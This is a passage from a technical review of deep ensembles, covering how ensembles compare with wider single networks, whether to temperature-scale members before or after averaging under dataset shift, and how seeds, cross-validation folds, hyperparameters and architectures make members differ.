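$$h(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt D}\sum_{i=1}^D\theta_i\,\phi(\omega_i,x).$$

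Here $\phi(\omega_i,x)$ is the output of random unit $i$, $\theta_i$ is its trained weight and $D$ is the number of units. The model predicts a number instead of a class. If $D$ exceeds the number of training examples $N$, the model is overparameterised and can fit every training example exactly. Many weight settings achieve this fit, and training picks the one with the smallest weights.

As $D$ grows without limit, the randomness averages out and the model approaches a fixed function:

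$$h_\infty(x)=k(x)^\top K^{-1}y.$$

The vector $k(x)$ measures how similar $x$ is to each training input, the matrix $K$ holds the similarities among training inputs, and $y$ lists the training targets. A model of finite width predicts $h_\infty(x)$ plus an error that depends on its randomly drawn units. The central step of the proof shows that this error averages to zero over the draws if the model is overparameterised. An infinitely large ensemble of finite models therefore makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. This holds at every input $x$, including shifted inputs.

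A finite total of $MD$ units can be split among $M$ models of $D$ units each or used in one model. Both options have the same average prediction, $h_\infty$, so any difference in performance comes from their random errors. If one small model has a variance of 0.08 at some input, an ensemble of four has a variance of 0.02. A single model's variance is roughly inversely proportional to its number of units, so a model with four times as many units also has a variance of about 0.02. Dern and colleagues conclude that the two should perform about equally on both in-distribution and shifted data.

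The result rests on several assumptions:

- The task is regression with squared error, so the theorem does not cover classification or calibration.
- The first layer does not learn, whereas learning useful features in every layer is much of what real networks do.
- The random units must not produce extreme values too often, a mild condition.
- Training uses little or no penalty on large weights. With a small penalty $\lambda$, the gap between the infinite ensemble and the infinite model grows at most in proportion to $\lambda$.

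The benefit of averaging also depends on the weights at which training starts. In the infinite-width analysis by He and colleagues, each network keeps part of the random function it computes before training, so even infinitely wide networks differ and averaging them still helps. In the analysis by Dern and colleagues, training starts from weights of zero, so this source of difference is absent.

They checked the prediction on small neural networks, using 12,000 examples from a dataset of California house prices. Ensembles of three-layer networks had about the same error as single networks with the same total number of weights. This supports the theory outside its strict assumptions, but small networks predicting house prices are very different from image classifiers under shift.

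Model size also relates to width differently in theory and in experiments. A random-feature model four times the size is four times as wide. In an ordinary network, doubling the width roughly quadruples the weights, so a single network with as many weights as an ensemble of four is only twice as wide as a member. If variance is inversely proportional to width, the wide network has half a member's variance, while the ensemble has a quarter. Dern and colleagues describe the WideResNet-18-4 as having four times the width. If that means four times the width of a ResNet-18, it has about four times as many weights as an ensemble of four ResNet-18s, and this rule would predict the tie between them.

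### What a match costs

Ensembles can still be preferable even if they fall on the same line as single networks when accuracy under shift is plotted against in-distribution accuracy, because, as Abe and colleagues concede, training a single network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward. They call ensembling a reliable way to improve a network, both in-distribution and under shift, and suggest that the choice may depend on practical matters such as the compute budget.

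*When Ensembling Smaller Models is More Efficient than Single Large Models* (Kondratyuk, Tan and colleagues, 2020) and *Wisdom of Committees* (Wang, Kondratyuk and colleagues, 2020) measured that budget in arithmetic operations per prediction. *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov, 2020) held the total number of weights fixed and tuned the training settings separately for each network size. The table gives one result from each paper, all on in-distribution data.

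| Source and dataset | Ensemble | Single network | Accuracy | Cost, ensemble against single |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kondratyuk and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Eight WideResNet-16-2 | One WideResNet-16-8 | Both 95% | 80 against 150 million operations |
| Wang and colleagues, ImageNet | Two EfficientNet-B5 | One EfficientNet-B7 | About equal | 20.5 against 37 billion operations |
| Chirkova and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | Sixteen thin WideResNets | One WideResNet-28-10 | 82.5% against 80.6% | Same number of weights |

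If the accuracy line holds, the sixteen thin networks should also be more accurate than the wide one on shifted data. They would still have a real advantage, because they would reach a better point on the line with the same number of weights.

Ensembles lose their advantage over single networks when the networks are small. Kondratyuk and colleagues found that ensembles of EfficientNet-B0, the smallest in its family, used operations less efficiently than the next size up, while two B3 networks beat one B4 with fewer operations. Chirkova and colleagues found that splitting a fixed number of weights among several networks helped for all but the smallest totals. The usual explanation is that small networks make mostly systematic errors, which all members share, whereas a large network's errors depend more on its random initialization. A single network's accuracy also levels off as it gets wider,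 so past some size, using the extra weights for a second network improves accuracy more than widening the first.

*On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (2020) reports the same advantage for NLL. It also reports that a few medium-sized networks run only moderately slower than one wide network with the same total number of weights. Running the ensemble members on separate machines may make up for the slower speed. Wang and colleagues report that an ensemble often takes much less total computation to train than an equally accurate single network.

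Cascades further reduce the computation needed for prediction by running one network first and the next only if the first is not confident enough. Wang and colleagues matched the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7 this way with an average of 5.4 times fewer operations. Under shift, the reduction would probably be smaller, since lower confidence sends more images to the later networks. When the first network is confidently wrong, the cascade stops without running the other members, whose disagreement might have revealed the error.

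These comparisons suit networks trained from scratch, but many engineers now download a large pretrained network and fine-tune it. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) argues that full ensembles are often impractical in that setting, because training and running several large networks takes a lot of compute and the fine-tuned members tend to be too similar. A larger pretrained network may also be available to download, which makes it much easier to find a strong single network to compare with the ensemble.

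### The failed width test of 2019

In the 2019 benchmark, doubling a network's width did not help on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. This result may not contradict the claim that larger networks can replace ensembles, because the wide networks were not selected to match the ensemble's in-distribution accuracy. The accuracy line predicts that a wider network will do better on corrupted images only if it is also more accurate on clean ones.

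The test also used conditions where the later evidence is weakest, because single networks deviate from the line under strong corruption and in-distribution ECE does not predict ECE under shift. Even so, the variance rule suggests that doubling the width should have brought some of the benefit of averaging, and Ovadia and colleagues saw none. A stricter test would train single networks to match an ensemble's clean accuracy and NLL, then compare the calibration of both at every strength of corruption.

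## Experiments that combine ensembling with other calibration methods

Temperature scaling takes little compute compared with training an ensemble, and it can be applied to each member before averaging or to the averaged prediction. Averaging calibrated members can produce an underconfident ensemble, as theory predicts. Early experiments found this underconfidence, so researchers recommended averaging first. Those experiments mostly tested in-distribution data, and the largest study of natural shifts has since found that calibrating first works better.

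### Calibrated members, underconfident ensemble

Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, prove that an ensemble of calibrated members must be underconfident whenever averaging them improves accuracy. If each member's average confidence over the whole dataset equals its accuracy, which is a weak form of calibration, then the members' mean confidence equals their mean accuracy. The ensemble's average confidence cannot exceed the members' mean confidence, so any gain in accuracy over the members' mean makes the ensemble underconfident by at least that amount.

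The table shows the effect that Rahaman and Thiery (2020) measured in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-100 and fitted temperatures on held-out images.

| Predictions | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 70.8% | 0.098 | 1.17 | 0.411 |
| Ensemble | 78.4% | 0.059 | 0.782 | 0.308 |
| Single network with its own temperature | 70.8% | 0.021 | 1.07 | 0.396 |
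| Ensemble of networks with their own temperatures | 78.4% | 0.132 | 0.859 | 0.331 |
| Ensemble with one temperature fitted after averaging | 78.4% | 0.034 | 0.770 | 0.303 |

Calibrating the members reduced their own ECE to 0.021 but raised the ensemble's from 0.059 to 0.132. By Wu and Gales's argument, the 7.6-point gain in accuracy accounts for 7.6 of those 13.2 points. The other 5.6 or so come from disagreement among the members, which lowers the ensemble's confidence. The ensemble's NLL and Brier score also got worse, so binning errors in the ECE can't explain the increase.

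Rahaman and Thiery recommend averaging the members' probabilities first and then fitting one temperature to the average. Averaged probabilities have no raw scores, so they take the logarithm of the average, divide by $T$ and apply a softmax. The best $T$ was consistently below 1 in their experiments, so the averages needed sharpening.

They also tried applying a shared temperature to every member before averaging, choosing the temperature that minimised the ensemble's NLL. This did about as well as their recommended method. The fitted temperature left each member slightly overconfident, and averaging then brought the ensemble close to calibration. Therefore, it matters more whether the temperature is fitted to the members or to the ensemble than whether it is applied before or after averaging. Wu and Gales likewise found that the best temperature for a CIFAR-100 ensemble was lower than the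 best one for its members. Below, "calibrating first" means giving each member a temperature fitted to that member alone.

### Mixup and label smoothing make it worse

Some training methods already make single networks less confident. Mixup, for example, trains a network on blends of two images, labelling a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog as "70% cat, 30% dog". Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, trained ensembles of four WideResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with and without mixup. Mixup made the ensembles more accurate but worse calibrated. The same happened with Monte Carlo dropout and with BatchEnsemble, an implicit ensemble whose members share most of their weights.

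Their explanation is that the two corrections add up. Training on blended labels makes a network less confident, which helps a single network that would otherwise be overconfident. In an ensemble, disagreement between members already lowers confidence, so the ensemble's confidence falls further below its accuracy than any single member's does. Label smoothing, which moves some probability from the correct class to all the others, also harmed the calibration of CIFAR-10 ensembles, especially when it moved 20% or more.

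Rahaman and Thiery saw the underconfidence grow with ensemble size when they trained networks with mixup on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. A single network had an ECE of 0.073, and ensembles of four, eight and fifteen had ECEs of 0.124, 0.134 and 0.139. The increases over a single network are nearly proportional to $1-1/M$, the factor that governs the gain in Brier score. When they fitted a temperature after averaging, the ECE stayed around 0.03 at all three sizes.

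Wen and colleagues propose a remedy called CAMixup. After each pass through the training data, it compares accuracy with confidence for each class on held-out images, then applies mixup only to the classes on which the network is overconfident. It applied mixup to cats and dogs, which are hard to tell apart, in more than 80% of the passes, and to cars and ships in fewer than 10%. Compared with ordinary mixup, CAMixup reduced BatchEnsemble's ECE more than fivefold and lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points. On ImageNet, mixup raised BatchEnsemble's ECE only from 0.020 to 0.021, and CAMixup lowered it to 0.015.

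In *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration* (2020), Stickland and Murray gave each ensemble member a different augmentation and mixed in some unaltered images, and both accuracy and calibration improved on in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. They used AugMix, which distorts images without changing the labels, and this may be why they avoided the compounding that Wen and colleagues saw with softened labels.

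CAMixup relies on held-out data from the training distribution, so it removes underconfidence that might have helped under shift. Wen and colleagues observed that networks trained with mixup still became overconfident as image corruption got stronger. Their best results with CAMixup were an ECE of 0.004 on clean CIFAR-10 and 0.023 on the corrupted version. The second figure is low for corrupted images but nearly six times the first.

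### A large test on natural shifts

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 networks on eight tasks with natural shifts. Four of the tasks are medical:

- Estimating breast density from mammograms, with a change of scanner.
- Detecting disease in chest X-rays, with a change of dataset, scanner and patient population.
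- Grading diabetic eye disease, with a change of country and equipment.
- Finding tumours in the Camelyon17 slides, with a change of hospital.

The others use photographs. They include iWildCam, which contains images of animals; a set in which networks are trained on photographs and tested on clip art, paintings and sketches; and two sets whose test images show new subgroups of the same classes.

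For each task, Roschewitz and colleagues trained six architectures from scratch and fine-tuned four or five foundation models, which are large networks that others have pretrained on broad collections of data. They did this with each of five loss functions. They then averaged the predictions of random groups of three networks, keeping networks trained from scratch apart from fine-tuned ones. The total of 420 networks works out to one for each combination of task, loss, and architecture or foundation model. Ensemble members with the same loss must therefore have differed in architecture or foundation model, which makes these mixed ensembles.

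Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles were better calibrated on shifted data than their members were on average, whichever calibration method was added. The gain was larger in Brier score, which also rewards accuracy, than in ECE. Because the comparison is with the members, it doesn't show whether a single network as accurate as the ensemble would have done equally well.

Calibrating each member before averaging gave a lower ECE on the shifted test sets than fitting a temperature after averaging, but on in-distribution data the ranking reversed for five of the eight tasks. The same pattern held for members trained with a less confident loss. Roschewitz and colleagues ran significance tests on single networks trained from scratch but not on the ensembles, so the evidence for this ranking is that it recurred across very different tasks. They also state the ranking only for ECE, which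 is a weaker basis than a proper scoring rule.

Some calibration methods add a few images unrelated to the task to the held-out data, which had opposite effects on single networks and ensembles. Roschewitz and colleagues added about one photograph of a texture for every ten ordinary held-out images and labelled it as equally likely to belong to every class. If a network classifies the textures confidently, the fitted temperature rises, which makes all its predictions less confident.

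For single networks, calibrating with the extra images gave the best calibration on shifted data, even for medical scans that look nothing like textures. Plain temperature scaling with these images did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for shift, but it often worsened in-distribution calibration. For ensembles, the extra images often worsened calibration on shifted data too, and even more so in-distribution, regardless of the order of averaging and calibration. This is probably because the textures lower confidence to correct for overconfidence that averaging has already reduced.

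Without any correction after training, the best-calibrated ensembles under shift had members trained with both label smoothing and a penalty on confident predictions. This doesn't necessarily contradict Wen and colleagues' finding that softened labels harm ensembles, because they measured the harm on clean test images. Roschewitz and colleagues also saw this harm in-distribution, with worse ECE on five of the eight tasks.

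Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models were much better calibrated than ensembles trained from scratch. Fine-tuning foundation models, calibrating each one and then averaging gave the best results overall, both in-distribution and under shift. Roschewitz and colleagues also compared two single networks, a fine-tuned vision transformer and one of the same size trained from scratch, and attributed the improvement to pretraining rather than size.

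### Why the order matters

Fitting a temperature after averaging the members' predictions is meant to eliminate calibration error on in-distribution data. Calibrating the members first leaves the ensemble underconfident, which offsets part of the overconfidence that dataset shift usually causes.

In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the ensemble of calibrated members had 78% accuracy and an average confidence of about 65%. An ensemble with a temperature fitted after averaging would have a confidence of about 78%. If a shift lowered accuracy by 25 points, to 53%, and lowered both ensembles' confidence by 10 points, the ensemble of calibrated members would have 55% confidence, 2 points too high, and the temperature-scaled ensemble would have 68%, 15 points too high. If a milder shift lowered accuracy by 6 points and confidence by 3, the ensemble of calibrated members would be 10 points underconfident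 and the temperature-scaled ensemble 3 points overconfident.

Let $g$ be the in-distribution underconfidence of the ensemble of calibrated members, and let $d$ be how much further accuracy falls than confidence under shift. If both ensembles lose the same amount of confidence, then

$$\text{error}_{\text{average first}}=d,\qquad \text{error}_{\text{calibrate first}}=|d-g|.$$

Calibrating first is better when $d>g/2$, which is 6.6 points in this example. The calculation assumes that the gap between confidence and accuracy has the same sign at every confidence level, so real results will not match it exactly. It still explains why calibrating first can be better on shifted data but worse in-distribution, where $d$ is zero.

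It also reconciles Roschewitz and colleagues with the earlier advice. Wu and Gales compared the two orders on the standard CIFAR-100 test set, and most of Rahaman and Thiery's evidence also comes from standard test sets. Rahaman and Thiery ran one test on shifted data, CIFAR-10 images with added noise, where fitting a temperature after averaging reduced the ensemble's ECE from 0.151 to 0.017. However, they compared this only with an uncalibrated ensemble and single networks, not with calibration before averaging. The shift was also mild, since the ensemble's accuracy was 65% on the noisy images and about 71% on clean ones. The networks had trained on 1,000 images with strong mixup, which left the ensemble underconfident even on noisy images.

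Another of their results is consistent with the later study. They used features from a separately trained network to measure how far each ordinary CIFAR-10 test image was from the nearest training image. Confidence minus accuracy was higher on the more distant images, regardless of how much mixup they used.

Calibrating before ensembling adds a margin of underconfidence, much as label smoothing or texture images do. It has no special mechanism for detecting shift, so the margin helps only if it roughly matches the size of the shift. Calibrating first would also leave a larger ensemble of the same networks more underconfident, because by the $1-1/M$ rule three members show only about two thirds of the disagreement effect of a very large ensemble. The ranking that Roschewitz and colleagues found for ensembles of three might therefore not hold for ensembles of thirty under mild shifts.

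### Members with different levels of confidence

Calibrating the members before averaging has a further advantage when they differ in how overconfident they are. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, a standard network gives the wrong class a probability of 0.99 and a more robust network gives the right class 0.80. The right class gets an average of $(0.01+0.80)/2\approx0.41$, so the ensemble is wrong. If calibration lowers the standard network's confidence to 0.75, the right class gets $(0.25+0.80)/2\approx0.53$ and the ensemble is right. Fitting a temperature after averaging cannot fix this error, because it never changes the ensemble's predicted class.

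In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) calibrate standard and robust models separately, then average their predictions. They aim to overcome a common trade-off in which methods that improve accuracy under shift reduce it in-distribution. Roschewitz and colleagues cite the work as evidence that ensembles of diverse, calibrated models are more robust and better calibrated.

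The same effect may partly explain why calibrating first worked in the 2025 study, because its ensembles mixed architectures. The effect would matter much less for a seed ensemble, whose members usually have similar confidence, so the evidence for calibrating first in seed ensembles is weaker than the study's broad range of tasks suggests.

### Tuning the ensemble as a whole

*On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (Fredsgaard and Schmidt, 2025) compared tuning temperature, weight decay and early stopping for each member individually with tuning them jointly for the whole ensemble. Early stopping ends training when performance on held-out data stops improving. An ensemble may do better if its members train past the point that is best for each alone, so that they overfit a little and disagree more. Joint tuning generally matched or beat individual tuning across image, graph,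 table and text classification. The benefit was clearest for temperature and early stopping, while joint tuning of weight decay mainly affected calibration.

Joint tuning needs data that the members have not trained on, but holding out the same examples from every member leaves less data for the ensemble to learn from. Fredsgaard and Schmidt suggest giving the members held-out sets that only partly overlap. They use the same shared temperature as Rahaman and Thiery and confirm that it performs about as well as a temperature fitted after averaging. It should also have the same weakness under shift as that temperature, because fitting it on in-distribution data removes the ensemble's margin of underconfidence.

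A single temperature also treats every source of uncertainty alike. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, add a second constant that controls how far members' predictions spread apart. Let $f_m(x)$ be member $m$'s raw scores and $\bar f(x)$ their average. The calibrated prediction is

$$\bar p(x)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(1-c_2)\,\bar f(x)+c_2 f_m(x)}{c_1}\right),$$

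where softmax is the usual conversion of raw scores into probabilities. The constant $c_1$ acts as a temperature, and $c_2$ multiplies each member's distance from the average score. Heiss and colleagues choose both to minimise the ensemble's NLL on held-out data.

Suppose there are two classes, and the constants are $c_1=1$ and $c_2=3$. On one input, two members favor the same class by logit margins of 2.9 and 3.1. Tripling their distance from the average changes the margins to 2.7 and 3.3, and the ensemble's confidence stays at 95%. On another input, the margins change from 2 and 4 to 0 and 6, and the confidence falls from 93% to 75%. Raising $c_2$ can therefore lower confidence on inputs where members disagree and leave it nearly unchanged elsewhere, while a single temperature above 1 would make both predictions less confident.

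This would be useful under shift if members disagree more on shifted inputs. In toy examples from Heiss and colleagues, the method widens the region of uncertainty far from the training data. Their main experiments use ordinary test sets, including six text-classification tasks with ensembles drawn from several fine-tuned language models. On those tasks, JUCAL reduced NLL by up to 15% compared with the best existing methods, and on most datasets five members with JUCAL did better than fifty members with one temperature. These results don't establish an advantage on shifted data, and the value of $c_2$ still comes from in-distribution data.

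### Choosing without shifted data

An engineer without shifted data can measure $g$ by fitting a temperature to each member, averaging the members' predictions, and checking on a separate held-out set how far confidence falls short of accuracy. If $g$ is close to zero, the order of scaling and averaging hardly matters. This will often be the case when the members barely disagree, as with the fine-tuned DistilBERT networks that Seligmann and colleagues tested.

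If $g$ is large, the choice depends on the expected shift and on which mistake is worse. A temperature fitted to the ensemble works better when the data in use will closely resemble the training data. When a substantial shift is likely, the results on natural shifts favour calibrating each member first and leaving out unrelated images. In a hospital that sends every scan with a confidence below 90% to a radiologist, the second approach creates extra work while the scanner stays the same, but makes confident errors that nobody checks less likely when the scanner is replaced.

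If the training data come from several hospitals, the engineer can also hold one out of training and calibration to estimate $d$. One hospital is a small sample of possible shifts, so the estimate shows only roughly whether $d$ is above or below $g/2$.

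## Experiments on how members differ: seeds, data, hyperparameters and architectures

Averaging improves on an ensemble's members only where they disagree, so the members need to differ. The simplest way to make them differ is to change the random seed, but the data, hyperparameters, architecture or training method can also be varied. Varying hyperparameters or architectures usually produces more disagreement than changing seeds alone and a somewhat better ensemble, whereas varying the data mostly doesn't help. Much of this evidence comes from clean test images, and some of the gains come from better members rather than greater disagreement.

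### Why a different seed is enough

Members of a seed ensemble have the same architecture, data and loss, and they reach nearly the same accuracy, but their predictions differ. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) discusses this as the Rashomon effect, in which equally accurate models give different answers to the same input. A large network has far more weights than it needs to fit its training data, so many settings of the weights fit about equally well. The starting weights and the order of the examples determine which setting training reaches.

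Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, tried to explain why seed ensembles do better than Bayesian approximations, particularly under shift. They hypothesized that each training run finds a different solution, while most approximations explore the region around a single one. They trained two small convolutional networks and a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and compared pairs of networks by the angle between their weight vectors and by the share of test images they classified differently.

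Snapshots from a single training run had similar weights and similar predictions. Networks trained from different seeds had weight vectors almost at right angles to each other, and the predictions of every pair disagreed by about the same amount. The weight comparison is weak evidence alone, because reordering the units in a layer changes the weight vector but not the function, a problem that comparing predictions avoids.

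Fort and colleagues then drew samples around each trained network in four ways:

- Moving the weights in a random direction.
- Switching off random units, as in Monte Carlo dropout.
- Drawing each weight from a normal distribution fitted to its recent values during training, much as SWAG does.
- Drawing all the weights from a normal distribution that also keeps the main correlations between them.

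Some sampled networks had weights far from the original network's, but their predictions stayed close to the original's. None of the four methods produced predictions like those of a network trained from another seed.

Gillis and Trappenberg summarise the explanation as solutions separated by barriers of high loss. These barriers lie on the straight line between two solutions, but Fort and colleagues built a curved path between two networks along which the loss stayed low. Accuracy was nearly constant along the path, yet networks at different points on it made different predictions. Averaging the predictions of two solutions can therefore be useful even when a low-loss path connects them.

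The random seed sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. Fort and colleagues varied the two separately and found that each produced disagreement between networks, though the starting weights produced more. Data order had a larger effect at high learning rates, where each batch of examples moves the weights further. When both were fixed, runs on one kind of chip produced identical networks, but runs on another still differed slightly.

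Seed randomness also makes small ensembles unstable. Banerjee and colleagues point out that two ensembles of the same size, trained by the same recipe, can classify a borderline input differently. They tested ensembles of fine-tuned language models in a system that sends doubtful cases to a human expert. The ensembles let through far fewer wrong predictions than a single model and sent the expert only moderately more cases to review.

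### A fair measure of difference

A raw count of disagreements favours less accurate networks, because two networks can predict different classes only where at least one is wrong. If each has accuracy $a$, they can disagree on at most $2(1-a)$ of the inputs. Fort and colleagues therefore divide the share of images on which two networks disagree by the error rate. Theisen and colleagues use essentially the same ratio to bound how much voting can improve on the individual networks.

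Fort and colleagues derive two reference values for this disagreement. Let $a^*$ be the accuracy of the original network, $a$ the accuracy of the second and $C$ the number of classes. If the networks err independently and choose wrong classes at random, the share of images on which they disagree is

$$d_{\text{indep}}=a^*(1-a)+a(1-a^*)+(1-a)(1-a^*)\,\frac{C-2}{C-1}.$$

If two networks with 90% accuracy on ten classes made independent errors, spread evenly over the wrong classes, they would disagree on 18.9% of images, or 1.89 times the error rate. These are the images that only the first network gets right, those that only the second gets right, and those that the two assign to different wrong classes.

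At the other extreme, the second network is a damaged copy of the first, with predictions that flip at random with a fixed probability. Solving for that probability gives

$$d_{\text{copy}}=\frac{(C-1)(a^*-a)}{Ca^*-1}.$$

A copy that has lost no accuracy never disagrees with the original, while one whose accuracy has fallen from 90% to 85% disagrees on 5.6% of images, which is only 0.38 times the copy's error rate.

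Samples drawn around one solution behaved more like damaged copies, because they disagreed more only as they lost accuracy. Networks trained from other seeds disagreed much more without that loss, although their errors were still less independent than the first formula assumes. The gap between the two groups was larger for harder tasks and more powerful networks, including 50-layer networks on ImageNet.

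To test the methods under dataset shift, Fort and colleagues corrupted the CIFAR-10 images and drew five networks by each method. They measured disagreement with the entropy difference $D(x)$, up to a constant factor. Separately trained networks disagreed most, and the gap widened as the corruption got stronger. On photographs of house numbers, a class of images the networks had not been trained on, disagreement was 0.384 for separate runs, 0.153 for snapshots from one run, 0.155 for samples in random directions, and 0.087 and 0.034 for samples from the two normal distributions.

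Averaging separate runs also improved accuracy and the Brier score on corrupted images more than averaging samples around one solution, and combining the two improved them further. Fort and colleagues think this is why ensembles outperformed other methods in the 2019 benchmark, though a larger single network might have improved as much. The network in the CIFAR-10 corruption test was weak, with only 71% accuracy on clean images, but the ImageNet results followed a similar pattern.

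### Different training data

Bagging, the classic way to vary the data, made the 2017 ensembles worse. Banerjee and colleagues, citing a 2020 paper by Nixon and colleagues, say that bagging may add nothing in deep learning.

Cross-validation gives each member more of the data than bagging does. It splits the data into, say, five parts and trains five networks, each on a different four, so every example serves once as test data. Any two networks share three quarters of their training data. Medical researchers often already have such networks, because nnU-Net, a widely used program for outlining organs and tumours in scans, trains them by default to estimate its accuracy. Averaging them requires no further training.

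*Lost in the Folds* (Kirscher, Bujotzek et al., 2026) found that medical papers often confuse these fold ensembles with deep ensembles. Ten of 14 studies from 2020 to 2025 claimed to use deep ensembles, but seven of those ten had used cross-validation.

Kirscher and colleagues then compared five networks from cross-validation with five trained on all the data from different seeds, keeping every other setting the same. They used three datasets with outlines drawn by several experts: pelvic MRI scans, abdominal CT scans and photographs of the retina. They also held out a shifted group from each, respectively 4 patients from another site, 23 patients with cysts that distort the organs' outlines, and 95 images from another eye hospital.

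The table gives their results multiplied by 100. Calibration error is related to ECE and compares confidence and accuracy pixel by pixel. The failure score measures the average error among the cases a hospital would keep without review if it ranked cases by how much the members' outlines disagree. Lower is better for both. The last two columns give the advantage of seeds over folds on the shifted group, with 95% intervals. Negative values favour folds.

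| Dataset | Calibration error, folds | Calibration error, seeds | Failure score, folds | Failure score, seeds | Seeds' calibration advantage under shift | Seeds' failure-score advantage under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pelvic MRI | 19.3 | 16.7 | 9.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 (−0.6 to 6.0) | 2.6 (−0.7 to 8.1) |
| Abdominal CT | 19.6 | 18.3 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 1.5 (0.8 to 2.2) | 0.2 (0.0 to 0.6) |
| Retinal photographs | 19.9 | 17.9 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 0.8 (−0.4 to 2.0) | −4.3 (−11.7 to 0.3) |

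The outlines were about equally accurate on in-distribution data, but seed ensembles were better calibrated on all three datasets, and each difference was statistically significant. Kirscher and colleagues also conclude that seed ensembles detect failures better, but those differences are small and none was statistically significant.

The calibration estimates favoured seeds over folds on all three shifted groups, but only the CT interval excluded zero. A second calibration measure, which emphasises the edges of organs, also favoured seeds on all three groups, with every interval above zero. It remains unclear whether seeds or folds are better for detecting failures under shift, and at the new eye hospital, disagreement between fold networks may have been the better warning.

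Fold networks matched the experts' disagreements slightly better than seed networks on two of the datasets. On the retinal photographs, for example, the correlation between the ensemble's uncertainty and the experts' disagreement was 0.737 for folds and 0.729 for seeds.

This design can't show why the seed ensemble was better calibrated than the fold ensemble. The fold ensemble's members were trained on different subsets of the data, but each also had 20% less data than the seed ensemble's members. A third ensemble, whose members had different seeds and the same 80% of the data, would have separated the effect of different data from the effect of less data.

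### Different hyperparameters

Hyperparameters can vary without taking data from anyone. Wenzel, Snoek and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification*, combine this variation with seeds in a procedure that builds an ensemble of $K$ members:

1. Train a large pool of networks with randomly chosen hyperparameters. For the ResNets, the pool had 100 networks, which differed in the amount of label smoothing and in the strength of weight decay in each part of the network.
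2. Start with an empty ensemble and repeatedly add the network that lowers the ensemble's NLL on held-out data the most. A network can enter more than once, which increases its weight. Stop at $K$ distinct networks or when no addition helps.
3. Retrain each selected setting from $K$ random starts.
4. Run the selection in step 2 again on the enlarged pool.

The procedure can select a seed ensemble, which uses one setting with $K$ random starts. It selects a different ensemble only when that ensemble performs better on the held-out data.

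The table shows the clean test results for 20-layer ResNets and ensembles of four. Disagreement is the share of images on which members' predictions differ, divided by the error rate.

| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Single network | 68.2% | 1.178 | 0.064 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Seed ensemble | 72.6% | 0.971 | 0.059 | 1.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | Varied hyperparameters and seeds | 74.2% | 0.925 | 0.049 | 1.32 |
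| CIFAR-10 | Single network | 92.7% | 0.262 | 0.035 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Seed ensemble | 93.7% | 0.193 | 0.010 | 1.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | Varied hyperparameters and seeds | 94.0% | 0.192 | 0.012 | 1.45 |

Varying the seed accounts for about four fifths of the total drop in NLL on CIFAR-100 and nearly all of it on CIFAR-10. Varying the hyperparameters as well helped less with a stronger network, lowering the NLL of a WideResNet on CIFAR-100 only from 0.661 to 0.652.

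Wenzel and colleagues also ran paired significance tests on smaller networks. Ensembles with varied hyperparameters had clearly better NLL and accuracy than ensembles that varied only the seeds, but their ECE was not significantly better (p = 0.25 with three members and 0.33 with five).

On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, every kind of ensemble was more accurate than a single network, but the ensembles had similar mean accuracies. The gain from varying hyperparameters on clean images therefore did not visibly carry over to mean accuracy under corruption.

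The extra seeds in step 3 mattered little when the pool was large. For ensembles of five, Wenzel and colleagues compared the full procedure, which trains 50 networks and then adds 20 retrained copies, with a single selection from 70 networks that all had different hyperparameters. The two methods used the same amount of compute and gave nearly the same results. This suggests that an engineer who has already run a large hyperparameter search can skip the retraining and select members from the networks already trained.

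### Different architectures

Zaidi, Zela and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift*, vary the architecture instead. They train a pool of networks with different connections and operations, then add ensemble members one at a time by the same kind of greedy selection, except that no network can be added twice. One version draws the architectures at random. The other evolves them by using the greedy selection to pick promising parents, randomly changing one of them, training the result, and removing the oldest network from the population. Every trained network stays in the pool, which held 400 networks for the CIFAR datasets.

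The baselines are seed ensembles that each use one architecture. Two of these architectures, DARTS and AmoebaNet, came from earlier automated searches, and Zaidi and colleagues found the third with a random search as large as their own. They also tested anchored ensembles, in which a penalty pulls each member's weights towards a separate random draw instead of towards zero. Gillis and Trappenberg note that this brings the ensemble closer to a Bayesian posterior.

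The results below are for ten members on CIFAR-10. The first two columns appear to describe clean images.

| Ensemble | Members' mean NLL | Disagreement | Ensemble error, clean | Ensemble error, strongest corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds, random-search architecture | 0.438 | 0.82 | 10.8% | 41.1% |
| Seeds, AmoebaNet | 0.552 | 0.95 | 9.7% | 42.7% |
| Seeds, DARTS | 0.513 | 0.93 | 10.0% | 42.9% |
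| Anchored, DARTS | 0.411 | 0.84 | 10.2% | 44.9% |
| Varied architectures, random | 0.485 | 0.95 | 9.4% | 38.0% |
| Varied architectures, evolved | 0.493 | 0.94 | 9.4% | 37.4% |

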